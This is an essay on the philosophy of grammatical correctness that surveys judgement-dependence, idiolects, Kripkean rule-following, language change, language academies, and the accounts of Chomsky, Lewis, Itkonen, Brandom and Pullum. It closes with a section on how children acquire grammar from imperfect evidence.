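- The conditions are substantial, so they can't amount to "whatever it takes to get the right answer".
- The conditions don't presuppose any facts of the kind that the judgements should determine.
- Nothing else explains why the formula passes the other tests.

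The last test excludes pain. People can reliably tell whether they are in pain because they feel it, and judging that they are in pain doesn't produce the pain.

Wright thinks that red passes all four tests and that square does not. An observer has to look at an object from several angles to judge its shape, so the shape must stay the same in the meantime, and requiring this presupposes that the object already has a shape. Several people could avoid this problem by looking from different places at the same time. More seriously, people also measure shapes, and they trust the measurement if it disagrees with what they see. It takes experience to learn that careful looking usually agrees with measuring, so nobody could know this just from having the concept of a square.

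In this respect grammar seems closer to shape than to colour. A sentence can sound right or wrong when it isn't, much as an object can look a different shape from the one it has, and speakers correct their first impression when they have other reasons to. They reject "More people have been to Russia than I have" when they can't say what it compares, and they accept "The horse raced past the barn fell" after trying *ridden* in place of *raced*. Researchers also had to discover how reliably some sentences mislead careful readers, so nobody could have known by reflection alone that their judgements were right.

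People can check a shape with a ruler instead of relying on another opinion about it, but a speaker who overrules one judgement about a sentence usually relies on other judgements, about what it means or about similar sentences. Someone who thinks speakers' judgements determine correctness can therefore say that it depends on all of those judgements together, after speakers have used some to correct others. This view is much more plausible, but it gives up the original idea that a sentence is correct because speakers would judge that particular sentence correct.

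### One speaker and her own idiolect

Judgement-dependence faces a problem even for an idiolect, the language of one individual. It may look safest there, because it seems odd to tell a woman called Janet that she is mistaken about her own English. Many linguists say that a grammar describes what a speaker knows. If Janet's knowledge is about her idiolect, and her idiolect is whatever she believes it to be, then her beliefs are true merely because she holds them. Barber (2001), in *Idiolectal error*, thinks this can't be right, because a genuine belief must be about something besides itself. His examples concern word meanings, but the same problem arises for syntax.

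James Higginbotham was willing to accept that a speaker's language has just the properties she represents it as having. Alexander George tried to allow for error by defining a person's idiolect as the language she would settle on after observing other speakers and talking to them. Many people, for example, think that *livid* describes a shade of red. If Janet is one of them but would change her mind on finding that dictionaries give a much paler colour, then on George's account she is wrong about *livid* in her own idiolect.

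George's account is a form of judgement-dependence in which what is correct for a speaker depends on what that speaker would judge correct if well informed about other people's usage. Barber grants that this explains why people often accept correction, but objects that speakers don't normally aim at the language they would speak after further research. They want the person in front of them to understand, and that person may also think that *livid* means red.

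Barber's own solution is that Janet has beliefs about English, whose norms she can get wrong, and beliefs about how a particular listener will take her words, which can also be false. Neither kind is about her idiolect, which is only an abstraction that a theorist constructs from her beliefs. He concludes that people can be neither right nor wrong about their own idiolects.

By contrast, *Linguistic Normativity, Idiolectic vs. Social*, a blog post, treats a person's idiolect as a source of norms. Its author grew up in Birmingham saying "Oim gooing out", which was correct in his idiolect at the time, and he says speakers make errors when they garble the syntax of their own idiolects. This is compatible with Barber's position, because these errors are mostly slips in performance and Barber is discussing mistaken beliefs. The two differ more over shared norms. According to the post, someone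 who uses *disinterested* to mean "hungry" need not be making a linguistic mistake, and is at most violating a social norm. This is hard to reconcile with how people use dictionaries, since someone who looks up *disinterested* usually wants to know what the word means in English.

### The community as judge

Saul Kripke also thought that a person considered in isolation has no standard she could fail to meet, because whatever seems right to her will count as right. He argued that no fact about a woman shows that she means addition by "plus", but that other people may still say she does if her sums agree with theirs often enough. By saying so, they mark her as someone they can rely on in dealings that involve adding. Similarly, English speakers will come to accept a newcomer as one of them if she says things like "Fetch it quickly", but probably not if she persists with "Fetch quickly it".

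Kripke was describing when people are entitled to say that someone follows a rule, and he warned against reading this as a definition on which the right answer is whatever nearly everyone would give. His view is therefore not judgement-dependence, though the two are easy to confuse. McNally and McNally quote a footnote in which he considers the consequence that statements about the rules people follow neither state facts nor explain behaviour. If so, he thought, linguists would have to rethink Chomsky's notion of competence, which they use both to state facts and to explain behaviour.

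Wright's early view, which he put forward in 1980 as a reading of Wittgenstein, is closer to judgement-dependence. On this reading, a person alone cannot tell a use that fits her understanding of a word from one that only seems to. If she joins a community, she can be out of step with the others, which gives some sense to the idea of a mistake. But the community as a whole is in the same position as a person alone, because whatever it agrees on will seem to it to fit. McDowell (1984), in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule*, quotes Wright's conclusion that "for the community itself there is no authority, so no standard to meet". On this view, English speakers as a whole could not make a mistake about *is* and *are*, although George W. Bush could.

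In *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, Wright (1984) still considered this approach promising. He described it as rehabilitating a "thinner" notion of correctness than people ordinarily assume. But he distinguished it from Kripke's solution, which he doubted was even coherent. A sentence is true partly because of what it means, so if there are no facts about meaning, it is hard to see how there could be facts about which sentences are true, including the sentences in which Kripke states his solution.

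In "The Individual Strikes Back", Simon Blackburn (1984) objects that a community is no better able than an individual to answer Kripke's sceptic. He compares the members of a community to one person at different times. The sceptic asks whether a woman's answer today fits what she meant yesterday, and could equally ask whether her neighbour's answer fits what she means. If agreement between neighbours is enough to create a standard, then agreement among her own answers over the years might be enough without them.

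Paul Boghossian pointed out that people share many of their mistakes. On a dark night, someone might call a cow a horse because it looks very like one, and anyone else standing there would say the same. If the community's responses determined what the word meant, "horse" would apply to some cows. Similarly, asking more readers won't reveal the mistake in Pullum's sentence about Watergate if they all overlook the extra *from*.

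Robert Brandom objects that these views put the community in the place of the norm. They deny that an individual's judgement can make itself right, but they give that power to the group, so whatever the group takes to be right is right. Brandom adds that only the members of a community literally make judgements, and they disagree. Anyone who wants a single verdict from them has to decide who belongs to the community and whose opinion counts. Those decisions depend on norms about who is entitled to judge, so the explanation relies on the kind of thing it was supposed to explain.

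McDowell thinks that being out of step with other people falls well short of being wrong. He also worries about what Wright's view implies outside language. If the right use of "planet" depended on what people went on to agree about, it would be hard to maintain that Neptune was a planet before anyone had looked. That is a strong objection to Wright's view as a general account of meaning, but it matters less for syntax, because we can accept that English word order depends on English speakers in a way that Neptune doesn't. Wright's view could therefore be right about grammar even if it fails for words like "planet".

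### An illusion that everyone accepts

Every speaker's accepting a sentence at some moment is not enough to make it correct, though Wright's early view seems to imply that it is. In experiments, a majority of participants accepted "More people have been to Russia than I have". Suppose that every English speaker did. If one person then asked what the sentence compared, the others would soon stop accepting it, and nobody would think that English had changed.

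A defender of judgement-dependence can deal with this example by requiring that speakers first try to state what the sentence compares. That condition doesn't mention correctness, so it isn't empty. The Watergate sentence is more difficult. Requiring readers to check it for surplus prepositions would fail Wright's third test, because they need to know what English allows before they can tell which prepositions are surplus. Requiring them to read the sentence aloud slowly would be permissible, but some might still miss the mistake.

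One can also imagine a sentence that has its two *from*s 300 words apart and that nobody would ever recognise as wrong, however long they studied it. The natural reason for calling it wrong is that it breaks the same norm as "a disaster from which it recovered from", which speakers do recognise as a mistake. A defender could answer that the norm might have an exception for gaps of 300 words. A norm with this exception would fit every judgement speakers had ever made, as would quagreement, the rule that reversed verb agreement in very long sentences.

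However, when somebody points out a doubled *from* in a sentence of moderate length, people accept the correction for the same reason as in a short one, without asking how many words separate the two. They think the distance explains why they missed the mistake but doesn't excuse it. So it is reasonable to say that they would all be wrong about the 300-word version. A philosopher who doubts that norms extend beyond people's actual responses won't be convinced, but that doubt applies just as much to addition.

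### When "an adder" stopped being a mistake

Language change is much better evidence for judgement-dependence. The Old English word for a snake was *nædre*, and in the Middle Ages people spoke of "a nadder". In ordinary speech this sounded the same as "an adder", so a child had to guess where the first word ended. A wrong guess would show only when she said "the adder" or "two adders". Enough people guessed wrong that *adder* became the normal word. *Apron* was once *napron* and lost its *n* in the same way.

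*Pea* has a similar history. The older singular was *pease*, which survives in "pease pudding". It sounded like a plural, so by the seventeenth century people had begun to call a single one a *pea*. A child who makes the same mistake today with *cheese* may ask for "a chee", and her parents will probably correct her.

In the Middle Ages, English speakers began to hear "a nadder" as "an adder", but nobody believes that everyone who says "an adder" today is making a mistake. If correctness didn't depend on speakers at all, this would need some explanation, since a wrong sum doesn't become right when everyone repeats it. The first child to say "two adders" was out of step with everyone around her, and would presumably have changed if they had corrected her. Once whole villages said it and taught it to their children, a child who said it was following the local norm. Northern dialects kept a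 form with *n* for much longer, so which form is correct also depends on the dialect.

The mistake didn't end on an exact date, even within one village. For some time both forms may have been correct, or it may have been unclear whether the new one was. But a form can go from mistaken to correct without a sharp boundary, just as a man can go bald without the loss of any particular hair making him so.

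The change also bears on a question that Pullum takes from the legal philosopher Alma Diamond about how rules can come from the actions they are meant to regulate. He thinks the principles of Standard English can get their authority only from the practice of the people who speak and write it. This isn't viciously circular if each person is held to a practice that others have already established. A child who says "two adders" breaks the norm but hardly affects it, though the norm can be replaced if thousands of children say the same thing.

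However, none of this shows that correctness depends on speakers' *judgements*. Speakers changed what they said, taught and corrected, and their opinions could have lagged behind. Generations of schoolchildren learned that "It's me" was wrong and "It is I" was right, and many believed it while saying "It's me" all their lives. Suppose that every speaker had believed this, even after careful thought, but nobody ever said "It is I" or expected anyone else to. If correctness depended on judgement, "It's me" would seem to be incorrect in their variety. It is more natural to say that they all spoke correctly but had a false belief about their own language, as Labov's builder did about *anymore*.

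### An academy that speakers ignore

The Académie française, founded in 1635, is a language academy, an official body that publishes rulings about a language. In May 2020 it announced that *Covid-19* should be feminine in French, because the *d* stands for "disease" and the French word for disease, *maladie*, is feminine. By then most people in France were saying *le Covid*, with the masculine article, perhaps because they also said *le coronavirus*. The Académie suggested only that it might not be too late to restore the feminine. *Le Covid* remained common in France, although *la COVID* is usual in Quebec.

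If the Académie's rulings settled what was correct, most French people would have been making a mistake whenever they said *le Covid*. This is hard to believe, since they understood one another, taught their children the masculine and didn't correct it. The Académie's reasoning from the gender of *maladie* is sensible, but it can't show that French follows the rule here. Someone who says *le Covid* may still tell an interviewer that *la* is correct because the Académie said so. That answer would be evidence that the speaker respects the Académie, but rather weak evidence about the word's gender.

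Academies have more power over spelling. In 2010 the Real Academia Española advised Spanish writers to stop putting an accent on *sólo*, "only", which had distinguished it from *solo*, "alone". Many publishers and schools follow the Academy, so its advice can change what counts as correct spelling in the texts they control. But some well-known writers and newspapers kept the accent, and in 2023 the Academy made clear that writers could use it where they saw a risk of ambiguity. An academy can therefore make a form correct where people already treat its rulings as binding. Its authority comes from that practice, so it can't create the authority by issuing another ruling.

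### Grammar and arithmetic

It is much easier to imagine everyone being wrong about arithmetic than about grammar. In 1873 William Shanks published π to 707 decimal places, calculated by hand, but his digits were wrong from the 528th place onwards. Nobody discovered this until D. F. Ferguson recalculated them in the 1940s. For about seventy years the best value anyone had was wrong, and it would still be wrong if nobody had checked. The 600th digit of π did not gradually change to the one Shanks had printed, the way *nadder* changed to *adder*.

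Arithmetic has conventions too, such as whether to evaluate 4^3^2 from the left, as MATLAB does, or from the right, as Google does. If everyone worked from the right, the other reading would no longer be correct anywhere. But once people have settled on a reading, the expression's value doesn't depend on them.

The basic norms of English resemble the convention about where to start. If all English speakers began to say "Fetch quickly it", taught it to their children and corrected anyone who said "Fetch it quickly", it would make little sense to say they were all wrong about their own variety. But working out what these norms imply for a complicated sentence is more like doing a calculation, which everyone can get wrong, so all speakers could be wrong about a sentence with two *from*s far apart.

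The comparison with calculation has a limit. If English speakers kept doubling *from* and stopped minding when somebody pointed it out, the doubled form would eventually become correct, but no change in anyone's habits could alter a digit of π. Correctness is therefore less independent of speakers' judgement than it is of stated rules and frequency. A variety can have norms that nobody has written down and allow sentences that nobody has ever said, but it can't have norms that none of its speakers follow, enforce or would recognise. Speakers can all be wrong about a particular sentence only while they still keep to the norm it breaks.

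## What else could make a sentence correct

No single source among stated rules, usage and speakers' judgements sets the standard of correctness, but the three together might. Similarly, neither the length nor the width of a rectangular field determines its area alone, but the two together do. Most of the arguments so far have concerned one source at a time, so they can't rule out a combination.

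Usage, speakers' judgements and stated rules may underdetermine which sentences are correct. Everything that people have said, judged and stated so far is finite, and it might all fit quagreement, a rule that reverses verb agreement in very long sentences. The stated rule "a verb agrees with its subject" excludes quagreement only if "agrees" has its ordinary meaning, and people have applied that word to finitely many cases too.

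Philosophers and linguists have offered several other accounts of correctness. A good account should apply to sentences that nobody has said, distinguish a mistake from a new usage, and make clear whether most speakers can be wrong at the same time.

### A grammar in each speaker's mind

Noam Chomsky denies that there is a public standard for a sentence to meet. On his view, the facts that matter to a science of language are about the grammar in an individual's mind. Since 1986 he has called this grammar an I-language, for "internal" and "individual". An E-language is language thought of as something outside the speaker, such as a set of sentences or a community's shared practice. Chomsky considers I-languages "as real as chemical compounds" and E-languages "arbitrary" and useless for explaining anything, according to the remarks collected in Glackin's *So language. Very prescribe. Wow*.

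One of Chomsky's examples is the border between Germany and the Netherlands, where neighbours on either side officially speak different languages but can understand each other quite well. The line between the languages is political, and Chomsky sees no scientific reason to draw it there or anywhere else. His argument is convincing about the names and boundaries of languages, but weaker against shared norms. People in two villages may agree on hundreds of points of word order, and notice when a visitor gets one wrong, without agreeing on what to call their language.

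An I-language covers sentences that nobody has uttered, because a finite grammar can define infinitely many. In 1986 Chomsky also claimed that a speaker's grammar assigns some analysis to any sound at all, including a Japanese sentence or the squeak of a hinge. Pullum objects that the generative grammars Chomsky has proposed take no input, so they can't analyse what a person hears.

Chomsky can distinguish a slip from a new usage, but only relative to the speaker's own I-language. If the medieval child who said "two adders" when her neighbours said "two nadders" had *adder* in her I-language, she made no linguistic mistake, though her neighbours might not have understood her. If she had *nadder* and stumbled over it, she made a slip. Everyone might also overlook an error that their own grammars exclude, as with the extra *from* in Pullum's sentence about Watergate. But a whole population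 couldn't have the wrong grammar, because there is nothing outside their grammars for them to get wrong.

Chomsky then has to explain why "The dogs is hungry" sounds wrong and not merely unusual. His defenders treat a speaker's judgement as evidence about her I-language without accepting that the sentence is wrong. The philosopher Peter Ludlow adds that some judgements have nothing to do with the I-language. If he rejects "I ain't got no money", his grammar may exclude it, or his schoolteachers may have drilled him to avoid it. On this view, the feeling that people *ought* not to talk that way comes from class and schooling, which are not part of language in the strict sense.

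### Correcting people's doge

Glackin tests this explanation on "doge", a way of writing that no school has taught. It comes from a joke that began in 2013, when people shared photographs of a Shiba Inu dog surrounded by its imagined thoughts, such as "very excite" and "wow". The phrases follow rules, although they look like broken English. In doge, *so* and *very* can modify almost anything except an adjective. This makes "very drink" correct and "very tasty" a mistake, the reverse of standard English.

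People who enjoyed the doge joke enforced its rules. When someone described a rescue dog as "Much respect. So noble. Wow", a friend complained that this was too coherent and should have been "Much noble, so respect". In December 2013 the American congressman Steve Stockman attacked a rival with a doge picture that included the phrase "support Obamacare funding". Journalists understood what he meant but mocked him for writing grammatical English, so their complaint wasn't that he had failed to communicate.

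People who used doge, the language of an internet meme, had not been drilled in it by parents or teachers, yet they treated departures from it as mistakes. Glackin concludes that such attitudes can arise whenever people follow rules together, and that Chomsky's defenders need a reason to think ordinary grammar is different.

They have two reasonable replies. The first is that doge is a game played with English, and no child acquires doge as a first language. The second is that its players may have learned from parents and teachers to correct people's English, and carried the habit over to doge. Glackin answers the second reply with Chomsky's own reasoning that features shared by all human languages are probably innate. People seem to have attitudes about correctness wherever they speak, so these attitudes should probably count as innate too. If people instead acquire them through upbringing,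 each generation still inherits them along with its language. Glackin also mentions a speculative idea that humans might have evolved to correct one another because imitation is an unreliable way to copy anything complicated, and uncorrected errors would build up over the generations.

The argument works well against the idea that a feeling of incorrectness must come from school or snobbery, but it is less useful for explaining what makes a sentence correct. People everywhere find some foods disgusting, yet a biologist can study digestion without asking which foods deserve that disgust. Similarly, Chomsky could accept that attitudes about correctness are universal and leave them out of his theory of the I-language. Glackin grants this, and claims only that a complete science of human language would have to include those attitudes.

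### A convention among speakers

David Lewis showed how a population could have a shared language without anyone having laid down its rules. In "Languages and Language" (1975), he treats a language in the abstract as a function that pairs strings of words with meanings. There are countless such functions, including one in which "Fetch quickly it" means what "Fetch it quickly" means in English. A population uses one of these languages rather than another because of a convention. Lewis counts a regularity in what people do or believe as a convention if six conditions hold, with few exceptions:

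1. People conform to the regularity.
2. They believe that the others conform.
3. This belief gives each of them a good and decisive reason to conform.
4. They prefer that everyone conform, rather than everyone but one.
5. A different regularity could have served instead, because people would have had the same sort of reason to conform to it if the others had.
6. All of this is common knowledge, so that people know it, know that the others know it, and so on.

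Driving on the left satisfies these conditions in Britain. For language, the regularity is truthfulness and trust. Speakers try not to utter a sentence of the language unless it is true in that language, and listeners tend to believe what they hear. Both do so because they want to communicate. Lewis extends the account to questions and commands. A sentence is then correct if it belongs to the language in which this convention holds.

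The convention of truthfulness only restricts which *sentences* of English people utter. "Fetch quickly it" isn't a sentence of English, so someone who says it hasn't broken the convention. Lewis can therefore agree with Pullum that calling a string ungrammatical doesn't imply that anybody ought to avoid it.

Lewis's account also helps with a common complaint about descriptive grammar. Language Log's *Contractual Grammar* (2009) quotes a reader who thinks it absurd to defend a usage by showing that people have always said it, since millions of people have also committed murder. The linguist Mark Liberman replies that language is what the economist Friedrich Hayek called a "grown" order rather than a "made" one. Lewis's conditions explain why this difference matters. Murder would still be wrong if most people committed it, but driving on the left would stop being the British convention if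 nearly everyone drove on the right and expected others to.

For the same reason, Lewis can say when a mistake becomes a new usage. The child's "two adders" broke her village's convention as long as her neighbours said *nadder* and expected each other to. Once nearly everyone said *adder* and expected the others to, the village had a convention of using a slightly different language. A settled habit of the whole population can't be an error, because most people can't constantly violate their own convention.

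Lewis has more trouble with sentences that nobody has uttered. John Hawthorne pointed out in 1990 that people have no habit of trusting sentences too long for anyone to use. A listener who heard one would probably suspect that the speaker had lost track of it. Lewis replied in 1992 that the convention covers the part of the language people use, and that the rest follows from extending the grammar of that part straightforwardly. This reply relies on his view that some rules are more natural than others. That view excludes quagreement but has trouble where two sensible rules compete.

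Another objection concerns common knowledge. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated community whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. They don't know that another would have served as well, but their language seems as conventional as anyone else's. Lewis allowed that the knowledge might be tacit, or merely available to anyone who thought hard enough. This accounts for people who have never considered the matter, but not for those who have and reached the wrong conclusion. The simplest solution is probably to require only that an alternative exist, whether or not speakers know about it.

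Lewis was willing to accept, as a scientific hypothesis, that everyone who shares a language has a grammar for it in their head. But he denied that this is what sharing a language *means*, because people could share one even if the hypothesis were false.

### Norms that people know by intuition

Lewis starts with what people regularly do, but the Finnish linguist Esa Itkonen thinks that observing behaviour can never reveal a norm. He defends this in *Concerning the Synthesis between Intuition-based Study of Norms and Observation-based Study* (2005) with the English rule that *the* goes before its noun. If someone says "Man the came in", the rule still holds because the sentence is incorrect, whereas a single white raven refutes the claim that all ravens are black. Itkonen makes the same point about poker, where a full house beats a flush. If a player with a flush takes the money from someone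 with a full house, the players have made a mistake and the rule is unchanged.

Itkonen concludes that such rules are about what is correct, and that speakers know them by intuition. He adds that a grammar has to include correct sentences that nobody will ever utter and exclude incorrect ones that people do utter. Linguists who study recordings also rely on intuition. William Labov reported that fewer than 2 per cent of the sentences in his recordings were truly ungrammatical after he had edited the material. Itkonen points out that Labov needed to know which sentences were correct to edit the material and count the ungrammatical ones.

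Intuition can also provide evidence that a recording wouldn't. The linguist John Haiman's main informant on Hua, a language of Papua New Guinea, was his neighbour Kamani Kutane. Given two sentences that differed only slightly, Kutane would make up elaborate stories that suited one sentence and not the other, until Haiman understood the difference.

One objection to Itkonen is that his example is false as stated, because *the* follows a noun in "Ivan the Terrible". He answers that anyone who knows English understands which norm he means and disregards such cases. This is probably true, but it makes the certainty of the rule depend on an understanding he hasn't put into words, and his written statement of the rule is only a reminder of what speakers already know.

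Itkonen trusts intuition only in what he calls clear cases, and thinks linguists need observation to study variation, change and unusual uses of language. But it can be hard to tell which cases are clear. "More people have been to Russia than I have" seems clearly acceptable to many people until they try to explain it. Itkonen can confine the clear cases to very simple ones, such as *the man*. Even Geoffrey Sampson, who denies a boundary between grammatical and ungrammatical in larger structures, agrees with him on those. In 1987 Sampson joked that Itkonen had founded a discipline called "the-ology", and rules this simple do make up only a very small part of a grammar.

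Jordan Zlatev and Johan Blomberg share Itkonen's belief in norms but disagree with him about how people know them. Their argument appears in Mäkilähde and Möttönen's workshop programme, *Exploring normativity in language and linguistics*. They compare norms of language to bodily habits, such as the feeling that one way of sitting is right. They argue that people follow these norms without being clearly aware of them, and that intuition detects only breaches. This fits a speaker who senses that "the book that Bill married the woman who illustrated" is wrong but can't say what rule it breaks. Itkonen's description seems to fit *the man* better, since almost anyone can say which order is right.

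Itkonen holds that norms are social, although each speaker has a mental version of them. A language changes when the community accepts a speaker's innovation, so "two adders" was a mistake until it was accepted. Any number of people can break a rule without refuting it, but he concedes that a rule would stop existing if nobody acted on it.

That concession gives observation a larger role than the example of *the man* suggests. Suppose a schoolteacher has a strong intuition that "It is I" is correct and "It's me" is not. To find out whether this is still a norm of English, she has to check what other people say and accept. Millions of utterances could show that her rule has lapsed, even though no single utterance could refute it.

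### Holding one another to account

Robert Brandom agrees that behaviour described without any mention of right and wrong can't yield a norm. He looks for norms in how people treat one another's actions, whether or not they have put a rule into words. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he imagines a community in which people may enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf from the right kind of tree. The others might beat someone who enters without one, or stop treating him as entitled to attend a weekly festival. The second penalty changes what he is permitted to do, so the norm about entering the hut is enforced through another norm about who may attend the festival.

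Brandom uses such practices to explain what people mean. In *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice* (2015), he describes conversation as a kind of scorekeeping, in which each person keeps track of what everyone is committed and entitled to. People can be committed to more than they realise. Suppose a listener knows that all the yachts in the harbour are sloops, and a woman tells him that the *John B.* is a yacht in the harbour. He counts her as committed to the claim that it is a sloop, even if she has no idea that it is one.

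His theory is about the content of assertions, not syntax, but it extends naturally to grammar. An English speaker becomes committed to using the verb forms that English requires, much as Alan Millar says that joining a practice commits a person to its rules. Her listeners keep score when they correct "the dogs is", or wince and let it pass. Since she may be committed to more than she realises, her commitments could include forms in sentences that nobody has uttered.

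Brandom also allows for widespread error. He gives no person or group the final word, because anyone who keeps score can distinguish what other people treat as correct from what is correct. A listener who notices a doubled *from* can hold that everyone else has missed it. It is harder to say when a mistake becomes a new usage, because neighbours who stop correcting "two adders" may have accepted a new word or become careless about the old one.

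This difficulty is part of a larger objection. Brandom rejected both regulism, which makes every norm an explicit rule, and regularism, which reduces norms to regular behaviour. Critics argue that his middle way has the same problems. All the corrections English speakers have made to one another's verbs fit quagreement as well as agreement. If the implicit norm is just the pattern in those corrections, nothing determines which of the two it is. Counting only the corrections speakers make *rightly* leaves unexplained what makes a correction right.

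Brandom accepts the second option. He doesn't try to explain norms in non-normative terms, so he can say that the practice of correcting people has its own standards of right and wrong. This is consistent, but it doesn't explain what makes *is* right and *are* wrong in a sentence longer than any yet produced. *Brandom on the sources of normativity* calls the opening chapter of *Making It Explicit* one of its most unsatisfactory parts. A weakness there would matter for the whole book, since Brandom wants to explain meaning starting from the concept of a social norm.

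### Adjusting rules, judgements and usage

Reflective equilibrium, the method that Pullum recommends for syntax, uses all three of the original sources. A linguist proposes rules and compares them with speakers' judgements and with what people say and write. Where these conflict, the linguist revises whichever has the least support from the others, and continues until they all fit together. Nelson Goodman described the method for logic in 1955, and John Rawls named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls compared the study of justice to describing a native speaker's sense of what is grammatical.

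Any of the three sources may have to be set aside. The rule is set aside for split infinitives. In 1930 the grammarian George Curme published pages of split infinitives from literary works and argued that it was a mistake to avoid them. As Pullum notes, Curme had to state the ban before he could look for sentences that violated it. Speakers' first judgement is set aside for "More people have been to Russia than I have", which they accept at first but reject once they reflect. Usage is set aside for "The key to the cabinets are missing", since people do say such things but correct them when they notice.

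Critics of reflective equilibrium often say that people can reach it and still be wrong. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett argued in 1980 that some people accept the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a coin is more likely to land heads after a run of tails, both as a general rule and in particular cases. These people's rules and judgements agree, but the belief is false. The objection is weaker for grammar. If English speakers' rules, careful judgements and usage all agreed and continued to agree, it would be hard to say what was still wrong with their English. So for most ordinary sentences, the three sources together may come close to settling what is correct.

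However, Pullum offers reflective equilibrium as a way to find out what is correct, not as an account of what *makes* a sentence correct. For that, he relies on speakers' practice and the constraints they have tacitly grasped. He holds that speakers' systems of constraints overlap but are not identical, and that later changes in the language begin with the small differences between them. He thinks this might reassure the linguist Nick Riemer, who worries that teaching students about one true grammar also teaches them to defer to authority.

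These constraints are general statements about structure, so they also apply to sentences that nobody has uttered. Pullum also thinks that treating grammar as approximate compliance with constraints protects it from Kripke's sceptic, but it is not clear why, because a linguist can write quagreement as a constraint too. Preferring the simpler constraint would exclude quagreement, but Pullum would then need something like Lewis's appeal to natural rules.

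Pullum separates mistakes from other departures by asking what the speaker is doing. English puts the object after the verb, so "The old tree the house shades" is incorrect, but a poet imitating eighteenth-century verse might choose that order. A listener who notices an odd sentence can ask whether the speaker is joking, drunk, foreign or pretending to be someone else. These questions work less well for a sincere innovator. If a woman's system has always allowed a form that her neighbours' systems exclude, she hasn't made a slip. Whether she has made a mistake in Standard English depends on how much the other speakers' systems agree, and Pullum doesn't say how much agreement is enough.

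### The accounts compared

The answers for Brandom extend his theory from assertions to grammar.

| Account | Does it cover sentences never uttered? | Does it distinguish a mistake from a new usage? | Does it allow widespread error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chomsky: a grammar in each mind | Yes, because each speaker's grammar defines an unlimited set | Only within one person, as a slip or a changed grammar | In speech and judgement, but a population can't have the wrong grammar |
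| Lewis: a convention | Yes, if natural rules extend the part that people use | Yes, by whether the old convention still holds | About rare sentences, but not in a settled habit |
| Itkonen: social norms known by intuition | Yes, most securely in clear cases | Yes, by whether the community has accepted the innovation | Yes, until nobody acts on the rule any more |
| Brandom: norms implicit in practice | Yes, if the practice really fixes one norm | Not clearly, since a lack of correction can mean acceptance or carelessness | Yes, because no group has the final word |
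| Pullum: overlapping constraints, found by reflective equilibrium | Yes, because constraints are general | Often, by what the speaker is doing, but less clearly for sincere innovators | Yes, where other evidence exposes the error |

Some of these accounts are compatible, because they explain different things. Lewis could be right about what makes English the language of a population, and Pullum about how linguists should work out its grammar. Chomsky's theory of the individual mind would be compatible with both if he gave up his claim that the idea of a public language makes no sense.

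The remaining disagreement is clearest in the case of a speaker like Jones, whose unusual grammar leads him to say "The podcast are good". Suppose Jones hears his neighbours say "The podcast is good" and decides that he has been getting it wrong. Chomsky has to say that Jones has only learned how other people talk, whereas on the other accounts Jones can be right that his own sentence was a mistake.

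## How children learn a standard from imperfect evidence

Children typically acquire most of their grammar by the age of four, according to the textbook chapter *The acquisition of morphosyntax*. Nobody states the rules to them, and most parents couldn't. A two-year-old also can't ask about verb agreement, as an adult could. The speech children hear contains slips, usually with no sign that they are slips. Parents could pass on their own judgements by correcting children's mistakes, but they seldom correct grammar, and children often ignore them when they do.

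Children can't learn a language by memorising its correct sentences, because there are too many. In one textbook's example, 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs are enough to make 100 million three-word sentences like "Cats detest lemons". A child who memorised one every second would need more than three years. If she also learned ten adjectives and put one before each noun, she would need more than 317 years. Children therefore have to go beyond the sentences they have heard, and they get little warning when they go too far.

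### Parents correct the facts

In 1970, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon studied transcripts of three American children, known as Adam, Eve and Sarah, and found that their parents' approval depended mostly on whether a sentence was true. When Eve said "He a girl" about her mother, her mother accepted it because she was female. Another parent rejected the grammatical sentence "There's the animal farmhouse" because the building was a lighthouse. The parents also understood ungrammatical sentences about as often as grammatical ones, so the children could usually get what they wanted despite their mistakes.

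Some parents do try to correct grammar. The psychologist Martin Braine spent several weeks trying to stop his two-year-old daughter from saying "other one spoon". He got her to repeat "other", then "spoon", then "other spoon", but then she asked him for the "other one spoon". David McNeill recorded a child who said "Nobody don't like me" and a mother who kept supplying "Nobody likes me". After many repetitions she told the child to listen carefully, and the child replied, "Oh! Nobody don't likes me." The child had learned to add the *s* to *like* but had kept the *don't* that the mother was trying to correct.

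Marcus, Ullman and colleagues (1990) quote a similar conversation in *Overregularization*, about a teacher who "holded" some baby rabbits. The adult used *held* in two of three questions, but the child still said at the end that the teacher "holded them loosely". These stories may exaggerate how useless correction is, since they are memorable partly because the children are so stubborn.

Parents might give less obvious feedback, for example by asking "What?" more often after a mistake. James Morgan and Lisa Travis looked for such patterns in the parents' replies to Adam, Eve and Sarah. When a sentence was ungrammatical, Adam's parents were more likely to ask for clarification or expand it, and Eve's were more likely to expand it or repeat part of it. Sarah's parents, however, gave every type of reply studied more often when her sentence was grammatical. Marcus and colleagues point out that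 a child can't use such feedback without knowing which pattern her parents follow.

Even consistent differences in how parents respond to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences might not help a child much. Suppose parents query 30 per cent of ungrammatical sentences and 20 per cent of grammatical ones. After one query, a child who had no idea beforehand whether her sentence was correct would be only 60 per cent sure that it was wrong. *Negative evidence in language acquisition* (Marcus, 1993) estimates that, with this kind of "noisy feedback", a child would have to repeat a sentence more than 85 times to be reasonably certain that it was ungrammatical.

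There is better evidence for reformulations, in which a parent repeats the child's message in correct form. Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark reported in 2003 that parents of young children did this often, and more after errors than after correct sentences. A child who says "I falled" and hears "You fell, did you?" can compare the two. It is less clear whether children need reformulations, since many of their errors disappear after parents have largely stopped offering them.

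### Words that no adult has said

In 1958, Jean Berko showed children between four and seven a drawing of a made-up animal and told them it was a wug. She then showed them two and asked them to complete "There are two ___". More than three quarters of the children gave the adult plural of *wug* and of three similar invented words. They couldn't have remembered "wugs" from anyone's speech. Only about a third gave "tasses" as the plural of *tass*, another invented word, although nearly all could say "glasses". Many apparently knew *glasses* as a word before they had the general rule for words like it.

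Children also extend rules to real words that don't follow them, saying "mouses", "foots" and "comed". Linguists call this over-regularisation. It clearly departs from the frequencies children hear, since adults say "came" very often and "comed" almost never. Children often use the irregular form correctly at first and start making mistakes later.

*Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992) measured how often children wrongly add the regular "-ed" ending to irregular verbs, using 11,521 irregular past-tense forms from the conversations of 83 children. The median error rate was only 2.5 per cent. The errors began at about the time children started reliably putting regular verbs in the past tense, instead of saying "Yesterday I walk", and continued at a low rate into the school years. Children made fewer errors with the irregular forms that their parents used more often.

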